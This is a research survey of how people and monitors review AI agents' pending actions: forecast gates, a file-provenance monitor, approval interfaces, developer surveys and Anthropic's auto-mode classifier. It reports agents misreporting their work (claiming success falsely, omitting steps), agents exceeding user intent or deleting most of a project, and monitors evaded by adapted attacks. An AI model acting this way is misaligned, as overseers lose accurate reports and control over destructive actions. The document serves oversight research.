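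People often stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so the improvement doesn't show that they recognised the manipulations better. They also reported noticing manipulation less often when watching the agent (34%) than when working alone (41%). Every page was manipulative, so stopping the agent was never a false rejection.

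Tang and colleagues found that watching the agent narrowed people's attention to the path it had chosen. Participants looked at the product the agent selected and overlooked the alternatives. One said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took their attention away from the page.

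A log of the storage folder case could likewise keep the reviewer thinking about folder sizes and code rather than the scheduler. Participants in the Microsoft studies asked for help with this problem, such as seeing alternatives the agent hadn't tried and information it had looked for but hadn't found.

### Judging an action before it runs

Almost all of these results concern work the agent had already finished. Reviewing a flagged action is a different task, and in some ways an easier one. The flag singles out one action, so the reviewer only has to consider the steps that bear on it, rather than search 59 steps for an error that may not exist. If the flag also includes what is missing, as in "no access to the job scheduler", the reviewer has a specific question to answer. That is closer to the studies in which a better display of the record helped a great deal. A reviewer given a full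 log with only "allow or refuse?" beneath it is in much the same position as the participants in the Microsoft studies.

Other differences make it harder to review an action before it runs. A finished answer can look wrong, which gives people a reason to investigate. In Tang and colleagues' study, 70% of people working alone noticed and removed an extra item that a website had slipped into their shopping cart. Before an action runs, reviewers can see only a prediction of its result. They also can't try out a deletion on the real folder to see what breaks, whereas programmers can test code repeatedly.

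Time also matters more. Participants in the third Microsoft study took an average of 221 seconds per answer with the combined design. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 flags would take about 61 hours, compared with roughly nine hours at the ledger's median of 33 seconds. Each agent would also have to wait for its review. Reviewers in a hurry would probably read the summary and skip the steps behind it, and a misleading check mark does the most harm when they do.

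The reviewer of a pending action can still prevent the damage, though, and may have options besides accepting or rejecting the action. When Magentic-UI asked for approval during the first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest a different action. For the storage folder, the reviewer could tell the agent to search the scheduler's settings and then ask again.

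## Tests of whether the attached material is true

In the ledger study, Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct statements about an action. A working system has to produce such statements automatically, and some will be wrong. Researchers can measure how many are wrong without involving reviewers, for example by comparing a forecast with what then happens or an agent's report with the log.

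### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasts of an action's consequences make agents safer in simulated office workflows and household tasks. By default, the same language model acted as the agent and made the forecasts. The researchers compared an agent without forecasts to two other arrangements. In the first, the agent could request a forecast before acting and was free to ignore it. In the second, a gate obtained a forecast for each eligible action and sent the action back for revision if the predicted risk was too high.

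The table gives scores out of 100 for the office workflows. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, files and information.

| Agent's model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional forecast | Safety: gate | Work completed: no forecast | Work completed: optional forecast | Work completed: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
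| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Three runs of Qwen without forecasts scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for safety, so a change of two points may be due to chance. Optional forecasts had no consistent effect. The gate made at least three of the four agents safer, but two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, it raised the share of tasks finished with confirmed safety only for Gemini, from 20% to 33%.

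Optional forecasts did so little partly because the agents asked for them in fewer than half of the office tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. After a forecast in an office task, the agents usually changed the action, but they corrected an unsafe action at most 20% of the time. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that agents are reluctant to request simulations and often misuse them, for instance by overriding them with overconfident reasoning.

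Some forecasts were also wrong. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast put the risk at zero and ruled out any improper access, so the agent filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

In another run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecaster noted that the strip still had power but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. A reviewer who saw only the second score would not have known that the same model had just rated the same danger high enough to block.

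### What happened when researchers altered the forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents used the content of the forecasts by altering it in the setup with the gate. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or scrambled its key words. In another version, they reversed the risk assessment, so that risky actions were rated safe and safe ones risky.

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen scored 88.6 for safety, slightly more than with the real explanation, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers conclude that safety gains need not come from faithful use of the forecast. But safety would be expected to hold up in this test, because the verdict was left in place and the gate could still stop risky actions. The drop in completion suggests that the real explanation had helped the agent find an acceptable way to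 finish its work. GLM showed the same pattern, while Gemini did worse on both scores without a proper explanation.

Reversed forecasts brought Qwen's safety score to 90.1 and Gemini's to 100, but completion fell to 13.7 and 4.7. On safety alone, these wrong forecasts would look best. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that treats harmless actions as risky stops nearly everything, and the agent breaks few rules because it does almost nothing.

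The researchers also replaced forecasts with the observed results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. For Gemini, this raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7. The other two models became no safer, and all three still broke rules in some runs. An agent can still cause harm in a later step even when the account of the current one is accurate.

### How often forecasts miss side effects

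Zhao and colleagues also scored forecasts against recorded runs. Some models had high overall accuracy but detected few of the risky actions, which is possible when most actions are safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a forecaster detects 60 of them and wrongly warns about 45 harmless ones. It is right 91.5% of the time, but 40 of the 895 actions it labels "no harm predicted" are harmful. An action with that label therefore has about a 4.5% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% for all actions. This makes the label useful, but much less reassuring than its wording suggests.

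Forecasts are weakest where an action affects something it doesn't name. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the history of a session and a final action, and asked them to predict how the environment would respond. The correct answers came from running the actions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.6% of the 1,632 tasks right. On average, the models were right 43.5% of the time when the action changed nothing and 5.1% of the time when it changed at least one thing it didn't name, such as a nightly job broken by a delete command.

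The 5.1% probably understates how useful such forecasts could be. A prediction counted as a failure if it had a single wrong value, even one a reviewer would not have cared about, and refusals by some models also counted as failures. Nearly all the tasks with unnamed side effects also had long histories, so the low score may partly reflect models losing track of earlier events. Astra did much better than the other 19 models on tasks that combined an unnamed side effect with a deciding event more than 40 turns back, getting 33.5% right compared with their median of 2.2%.

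Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, looked at one cause of missed side effects. In business software, a company can add its own rules, so that changing one record automatically changes others. The team asked models to list every change that an action would cause, then compared the list with the software's audit log. The score is the overlap between the predicted changes P and the actual changes A:

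IoU = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

If deleting the storage folder removes the folder, frees space and breaks a report, a forecast that lists only the first two effects scores 2/3. A forecast can therefore score fairly high even when it omits the effect that matters, which here is the broken report.

Four leading models from three developers scored 38% to 42% with access to the company's rules and 10% to 11% without it. These tests used invented database tables, so the models could not rely on tables from their training data. On *World of Workflows* (2026), an earlier test built on a real platform, the same models scored 29% to 41% without the rules, perhaps because their training data included similar tables. Training data may likewise cover how job schedulers usually work but not which jobs run on this server. Nair and colleagues propose agents that look up the live system's rules before predicting.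 For the folder, that would mean reading the scheduler's settings.

Forecasts can also be too optimistic about the actions an agent chooses. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent planned for a game inside a language model's simulation, without knowing what the other players would do. Its plans succeeded more often in the simulation than when the researchers replayed them in the real game. Giving the agent more options increased the predicted benefit but not the actual one. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the general problem that choosing actions by their forecasts favours those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If an agent considers ten folders and proposes deleting the one whose deletion is forecast to do the least harm, it may have picked that folder because the simulation missed something that depends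 on it.

Other results are more encouraging. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports a score of 96.3% for stepping in before an agent's first hazardous action on one benchmark. In *JANUS* (2026), attacks on agents succeeded at an average rate of 28% when the guard was given only the first quarter of each run, but 7.2% when it was given the whole run. This favours flags, because a check on the next action has more evidence than a forecast made many steps earlier. But both results come from the systems' own developers, and they measure only whether a guard detects danger. A guard that stops the right action can still give a wrong account of what would have happened.

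### The ledger's monitor

The monitor behind the ledger tracks which files were used to make others, rather than using a language model to predict what an action will do. When an agent writes a file, the monitor records the new file as derived from everything that went into it, even if the agent copied nothing word for word. For example, if a report comes from raw invoice rows, the monitor still links it to those rows after the agent renames the report or attaches it to an email.

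Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations and 120 harmless actions.

| Verdict | Violations | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 107 | 5 |
| Unknown | 6 | 2 |
| Allowed | 7 | 113 |

The 240 cases are variations on 24 pairs of scenarios, so they carry less information than 240 unrelated cases would. The monitor detected 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the action itself and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps.

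The researchers then removed parts of the monitor or made its task harder. They also used it as a gate that blocked both violations and unknown cases, and counted how many of 120 attacked runs still ended in an unauthorised effect. Without a gate, 52 runs did.

| Condition | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Runs with unauthorised effects (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
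| Full monitor | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| No record of which files came from which | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| No accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| No comparison with the user's instruction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Partial records | 51 | 8 | 8 |

The monitor's detection rate for cumulative violations fell from 86.2% to 60.0% when it had no record of where files came from. When it didn't have the user's instruction, it missed more than half of these violations and raised three times as many false alerts, because it could warn only that an action was sensitive, not that the user had forbidden it.

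### Showing a gap as a gap

With partial records of where files came from, the monitor detected 63.8% of cumulative violations, about the same share as with no records. But the gate let unauthorised effects through in 8 runs, compared with 18 with no records. This is probably because the monitor can return a third verdict, "unknown", when it detects that its records are incomplete, and the gate then blocks the action. If links between files are missing and the monitor doesn't detect the gap, it is more likely to return "allowed".

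A monitor with only two verdicts would have to assign one of them to each unknown case. In the main test, "allowed" was wrong for 7 of 120 actions (5.8%). If the monitor had also allowed the eight unknown cases, that verdict would have been wrong for 13 of 128 (10.2%).

However, blocking unknown cases also prevents legitimate work. With partial records, the gate reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed to 76.7%, compared with 83.3% with complete records. The problem would be worse if violations were rare. If 1% of 1,000 actions were violations and the monitor's rates stayed the same, it would return "violation" for about 50 actions, of which nine would be real violations. It would return "unknown" for about 17, probably all harmless. An unknown verdict by itself is therefore a poor reason to refuse an action, though it does justify looking for the missing fact.

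The monitor can report only the gaps it can detect. Since the nightly job is not one of the agent's steps, the monitor could return "allowed" for the storage folder without mentioning the scheduler. Likewise, a simulation can report "no access to the job scheduler" as an uncertainty source only if its designers, or the model itself, treated the scheduler as something it should read.

### Accurate logs of inaccurate results

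A log written by the harness is much better evidence than an agent's recollection, but it can still mislead. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) points out that a tool call may pass through several programs, one of which may change it. An ordinary log shows the call and its result, but not what each program received, so a reader may blame the agent for another program's mistake. Language models that read such logs to find the cause did little or no better than chance. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the truth and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.04, compared with 0.77 for a method that checked each stage.

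A log can also accurately record a tool's false answer. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) deliberately corrupted about 15% of tool results. In chemistry tasks, agents looked up molecular properties that they could not work out themselves. They used a wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases where the researchers could tell whether they had, and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. Similarly, if a search of the project's code silently skipped one directory, the log would accurately show that the agent searched for the folder's name and found nothing.

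Labels added to a log are less reliable than the log itself. Adeniji and colleagues used an automatic rule that marked a result as verified if the agent had repeated the same calculation. The rule agreed only modestly with a human reviewer (kappa 0.29), and in 12 of the 14 disagreements it counted something as a check that the reviewer did not. Often the agent was just stuck in a loop. Two other people, who labelled runs without seeing the rule's verdicts, agreed with each other no better than the rule and the reviewer had. In the folder example, the label "verified that nothing uses the folder" would be an interpretation of the recorded fact that the agent searched the code and found nothing, and even careful readers might dispute it.

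### The agent's own account

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports mention about one action in eleven. To test how much a reader could infer from a report alone, they also asked a language model to use it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The model's lists matched the logs poorly, with an average score of 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. Reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not a developer later had to correct the agent's work, so an incomplete report is not a sign that the work needs correcting.

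Agents can also be wrong about whether they succeeded. *From Language to Action* tested language models controlling a simulated robot and compared their claims with the state of the simulation.

This 2026 paper found that every model that failed any trials reported success in some of them, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time.

There is little evidence so far on whether the reasons an agent states are what led to its action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents moved through a simple grid with walls, doors and keys. In three of the decisions the researchers examined, an agent tried to walk into a wall. When they asked the model about the same position without revealing the move, it correctly answered each time that the way was blocked. So an agent can state a relevant fact correctly and still act against it, although three cases can't show how common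 this is.

In tests with a faulty calculator, Adeniji and colleagues found that an agent's written reasoning can leave out a step that made its answer right. One agent multiplied 2 by 3, received 5, and continued with 6, reaching the right answer without mentioning the error. Claude Opus 4.8 silently corrected 260 of the 460 faulty results that the researchers could trace. The count is approximate because they identified these cases by searching for words that would show the model had noticed the error.

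For many flags, the agent's motive matters less than the facts. Whether deleting the folder is harmful depends on the nightly job, not on why the agent proposed it. A reviewer can check whether any code refers to the folder, but has no comparable way to check whether that was the agent's reason. This difference matters most when an attacker may have hijacked the agent, because a plausible stated reason could hide the real one.

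### When a flag and its explanation share an error

Suppose the model that checks actions mistakes the old storage folder for the live one beside it and flags the deletion as a threat to current data. Its explanation convincingly describes what the company would lose. The explanation agrees with the flag because both rest on the same mistake, and a reviewer who takes the agreement as confirmation will refuse a harmless deletion. The exact arguments would reveal the mistake, since they name the folder. A shared error can also make a harmful action look safe. If a simulation leaves out the nightly job, a risk summary based on it will too.

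A little probability shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that one forecaster misses a harm, and let ρ be the correlation between its misses and those of a second, equally good forecaster. The chance that both miss the harm is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two forecasters each miss 40% of harms and their errors are unrelated, 16% of harms get past both. If they always miss the same harms, 40% get past both, and the second forecaster catches nothing that the first missed.

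Using a different model may not make the errors independent. At the success rates Saban and colleagues report, all 20 models would have failed together on about 17 tasks if their failures were independent. They failed together on 631. The same tasks were clearly hard for all of them, although they may have given different wrong answers, and that disagreement could still have warned a reviewer. Zhao and colleagues also paired the Qwen agent with forecasting models from two other companies. The gate then raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own forecasts.

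Even very different models can make the same error when they lack the same information. All four leading models that Nair and colleagues tested did badly without the company's rules, and any model without access to the scheduler would have to guess about the nightly job. Running the deletion in a copy of the server would replace the guess with an observation, but the test will show no problem if the copy lacks the scheduler.

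A model that checks another model's claims can accept unsupported ones. The lenient model judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried on agents' reports accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human check found unsupported. They did not test whether this leniency arose because model judges can favour their own output, as earlier research has found.

The seven attachments therefore differ in how far they depend on a model's judgement.

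| Attachment | Independent record? | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Yes, if the harness copies them from the call | Another program may change the call before it runs |
| User's original instruction | Yes, if quoted word for word | It may be ambiguous or leave something out |
| Trajectory context | Yes, if it shows the recorded steps | A tool may have returned a false result, or a summary may misread the steps |
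| Uncertainty source | Only if it reports a known fact, such as missing access | It omits gaps that nobody recognised |
| Predicted consequence | No, unless it reports an actual test in a copy | It may miss effects on things the action doesn't name |
| Monitor's reason | Only if it follows from recorded events by fixed rules | A model's reason may repeat the error behind the flag |
| Agent's rationale | No | It may omit steps, claim checks that never happened or give a reason that did not drive the action |

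## Surveys and problem reports from people who supervise agents

In daily use, people who supervise agents see whatever their product shows them, and nobody checks whether their decisions are right. Evidence about these decisions comes from public complaints, a survey and usage records.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 reports, somebody had suffered harm, such as a wiped drive. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known damage. Of the losses for which the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% were at least partly permanent.

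The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. The user's review of the agent's actions was a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval request was uninformative. Six must therefore have involved both.

The 31 include the request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine because programmers often install software this way, but doesn't show what the script will do. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar danger with `cargo build`, which builds a program from its own code and components written by other people. If one component is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key (a login credential) and change their command-line settings. The request would show the exact arguments in full, but not what the build script does.

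Long commands can be just as hard to judge. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval request showed a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that makes the edit. Choosing that option would have let Codex make later `sed -i` edits without the user's review.

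Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative approval requests drive people to turn them off. Better explanations or evidence might therefore have kept some people from doing so, but would not have directly helped those who already had. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its protection against deletions to let it clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

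The counts don't show how often poor information leads to a bad approval, because people post about disasters and rarely about requests they read and refused. Labelling a request "uninformative" also doesn't show that its reader would have refused it if it had been more informative. The labels rely partly on machine judgement, since the researchers classified 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

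Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a provisional version of the files. At the end, the user sees a list of the changed files and decides whether to keep the changes. The real storage folder would stay in place until the user decided, but the list would show only that the folder was gone, not whether the nightly job needs it. In tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, but that result doesn't show how well people would judge such a list.

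### What products show at the moment of decision

Wang and colleagues also compared what agent products showed people when asking for approval, as of April 2026.

| What the person sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| A question with almost no detail | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The raw command | Claude Code's default for commands |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI when it asks for wider permissions |
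| The exact changes to a file | Claude Code's file edits, Devin's code submissions |
| An outline of the plan | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show more | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

Most requests concern a single command, and these tend to show reviewers the least, usually the equivalent of a bare flag or the exact arguments. Fuller displays mostly accompany file edits and plans. A display of file changes works much like an accurate predicted consequence, because the product has already generated the text it will write. It has no such list of changes for a command that hasn't run yet.

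None of the categories covers predictions of a command's side effects or statements of what a check could not determine. Microsoft's Agent Framework comes closest to flagging actions because of uncertainty, since it can refer a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. The comparison relies on public documentation, so it may miss undocumented features.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, so users could not approve or refuse what the agent did there. Codex offered an optional review by a language model, but users could only turn it on for all the tools in a session at once.

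A request can mislead the reviewer even when it includes the full command. Joshi, who built an agent harness and tried ten others, warns that hidden characters can disguise a command and that a model may describe a dangerous command in calm terms. If several requests are open at once, the reviewer's answer may also go to one they never saw. These are hazards for builders to test for. Joshi's account of the other products is from memory and doesn't show how common the problems are.

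### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance.

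The 61% includes developers who often skipped close review for only one of the seven types of action, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers also point out that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk. But 21% of all respondents often skipped close review even for reading passwords and other sensitive files. That was the lowest share for any type, and the highest was 36%, for using the internet or outside tools.

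Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. People who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so these results don't show that awareness makes people careless. But they give little reason to expect that a monitor's explanation will help much if it only reminds reviewers that a type of action is risky.

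Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people might also just do both, although careful code review in general showed no such link. The finding is tentative at best because it comes from a search through 76 pairs of habits and action types. In the same search, people who consulted documentation were *more* likely to approve reading secrets without a close look.

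These answers describe what people remember or are willing to admit. The survey had no question about which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings. The respondents were volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most because people had finished suspiciously fast. The main results were in the same direction for both groups of recruits.

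### What developers want to see

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 usable answers, a view of what the agent was doing and why in 35%, limits on what it could do in 34%, and ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19%. One developer wanted the agent to test its work and "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it."

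The wording of the question affected these priorities. When the researchers asked for the one thing developers would fix or add, only 13% of 97 answers concerned seeing what the agent did. Not everyone answered both questions, but among the 90 who did, the share also fell, from 28% to 14%. Developers seem to care more about seeing what the agent did when they imagine giving it more control.

Wu and colleagues recommend that approval requests preview which files or resources an action will touch and how it will change them. They hypothesize that such previews will lead to "closer review and better decisions, not only to more confidence," and leave this for others to test. The distinction matters because, in the Microsoft studies, a clearer display may have raised people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. The ledger study can't settle whether previews improve decisions as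 well as confidence, because it showed people only correct statements. To preview `python3 setup.py`, a system would have to work out what the script does, and it could get that wrong.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other developers had built on its models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users of Claude Code used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does before it hands control back.

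Experienced users might be monitoring agents instead of approving each step, and stepping in only when something looks wrong. In the developer survey, 57% said they supervised agents by watching the output and intervening when needed. But users could also interrupt more often without paying closer attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who approves actions automatically has to interrupt it. A turn without approval requests may also run longer, leaving more time for something to go wrong.

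The shift towards automatic approval is similarly ambiguous. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's report, includes the caveat that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have wanted the agent to be more independent from the start and changed the setting once they knew the product. The averages also don't show that the people who approved more actions automatically were the ones who interrupted more.

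*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, provides a check from outside Anthropic. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. Far more often, they let it finish and then asked for corrections, which they did after about 46% of prompts. Even people who left all the coding to the agent often objected to its work, so automatic approval doesn't mean they ignored the results.

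However, these forms of supervision suit some mistakes better than others. The surveyed developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users usually have time to notice a misunderstanding and can ask the agent to rewrite bad code. But a delete command may finish before anyone can react, and if it removes the only copy of a storage folder, the user can't recover it. The change in habits therefore seems reasonable for supervising code, but it doesn't protect against sudden, irreversible actions, which most need to be flagged.

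Wu and colleagues suspect that people who watch and interrupt their agents pay less attention to the approval requests they still receive. Nobody has tested this. If they are right, the flags that remain after people switch to automatic approval would reach reviewers who are less used to reading them.

### Letting a model decide most requests

Anthropic's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second language model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that routine actions, such as reading files, skip this check. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. In an interactive session, the agent turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

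Anthropic tested what information this model should have. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the model into a bad decision. When engineers put the explanations and results back, the model did worse on a set of harmful actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. For flags, this supports showing the tool call's exact arguments with the user's original instruction and leaving out the agent's rationale. However, the reviewer in these tests was a language model, and people may respond differently.

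The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Users know what they meant by such an instruction, so they should be able to settle this kind of doubt if they are asked to approve the action.

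If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a system with these rates would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so roughly one in six blocked actions would be harmful. If only one of the 10,000 were harmful, about one in 50 blocked actions would be.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, and says it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he notes that, by Anthropic's figures, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Manual review is also a weak standard of comparison if reviewers see little more than a raw command. The comparison doesn't show how auto mode would perform against reviewers who get better evidence about fewer actions.

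The 52 actions in Anthropic's test come closest to a record of harmful requests from daily use. Employees refused some of them, and somebody identified others as problems only afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many of each there were or what the employees saw when they decided, so readers can't tell which of the harmful actions they would have caught with a better flag.
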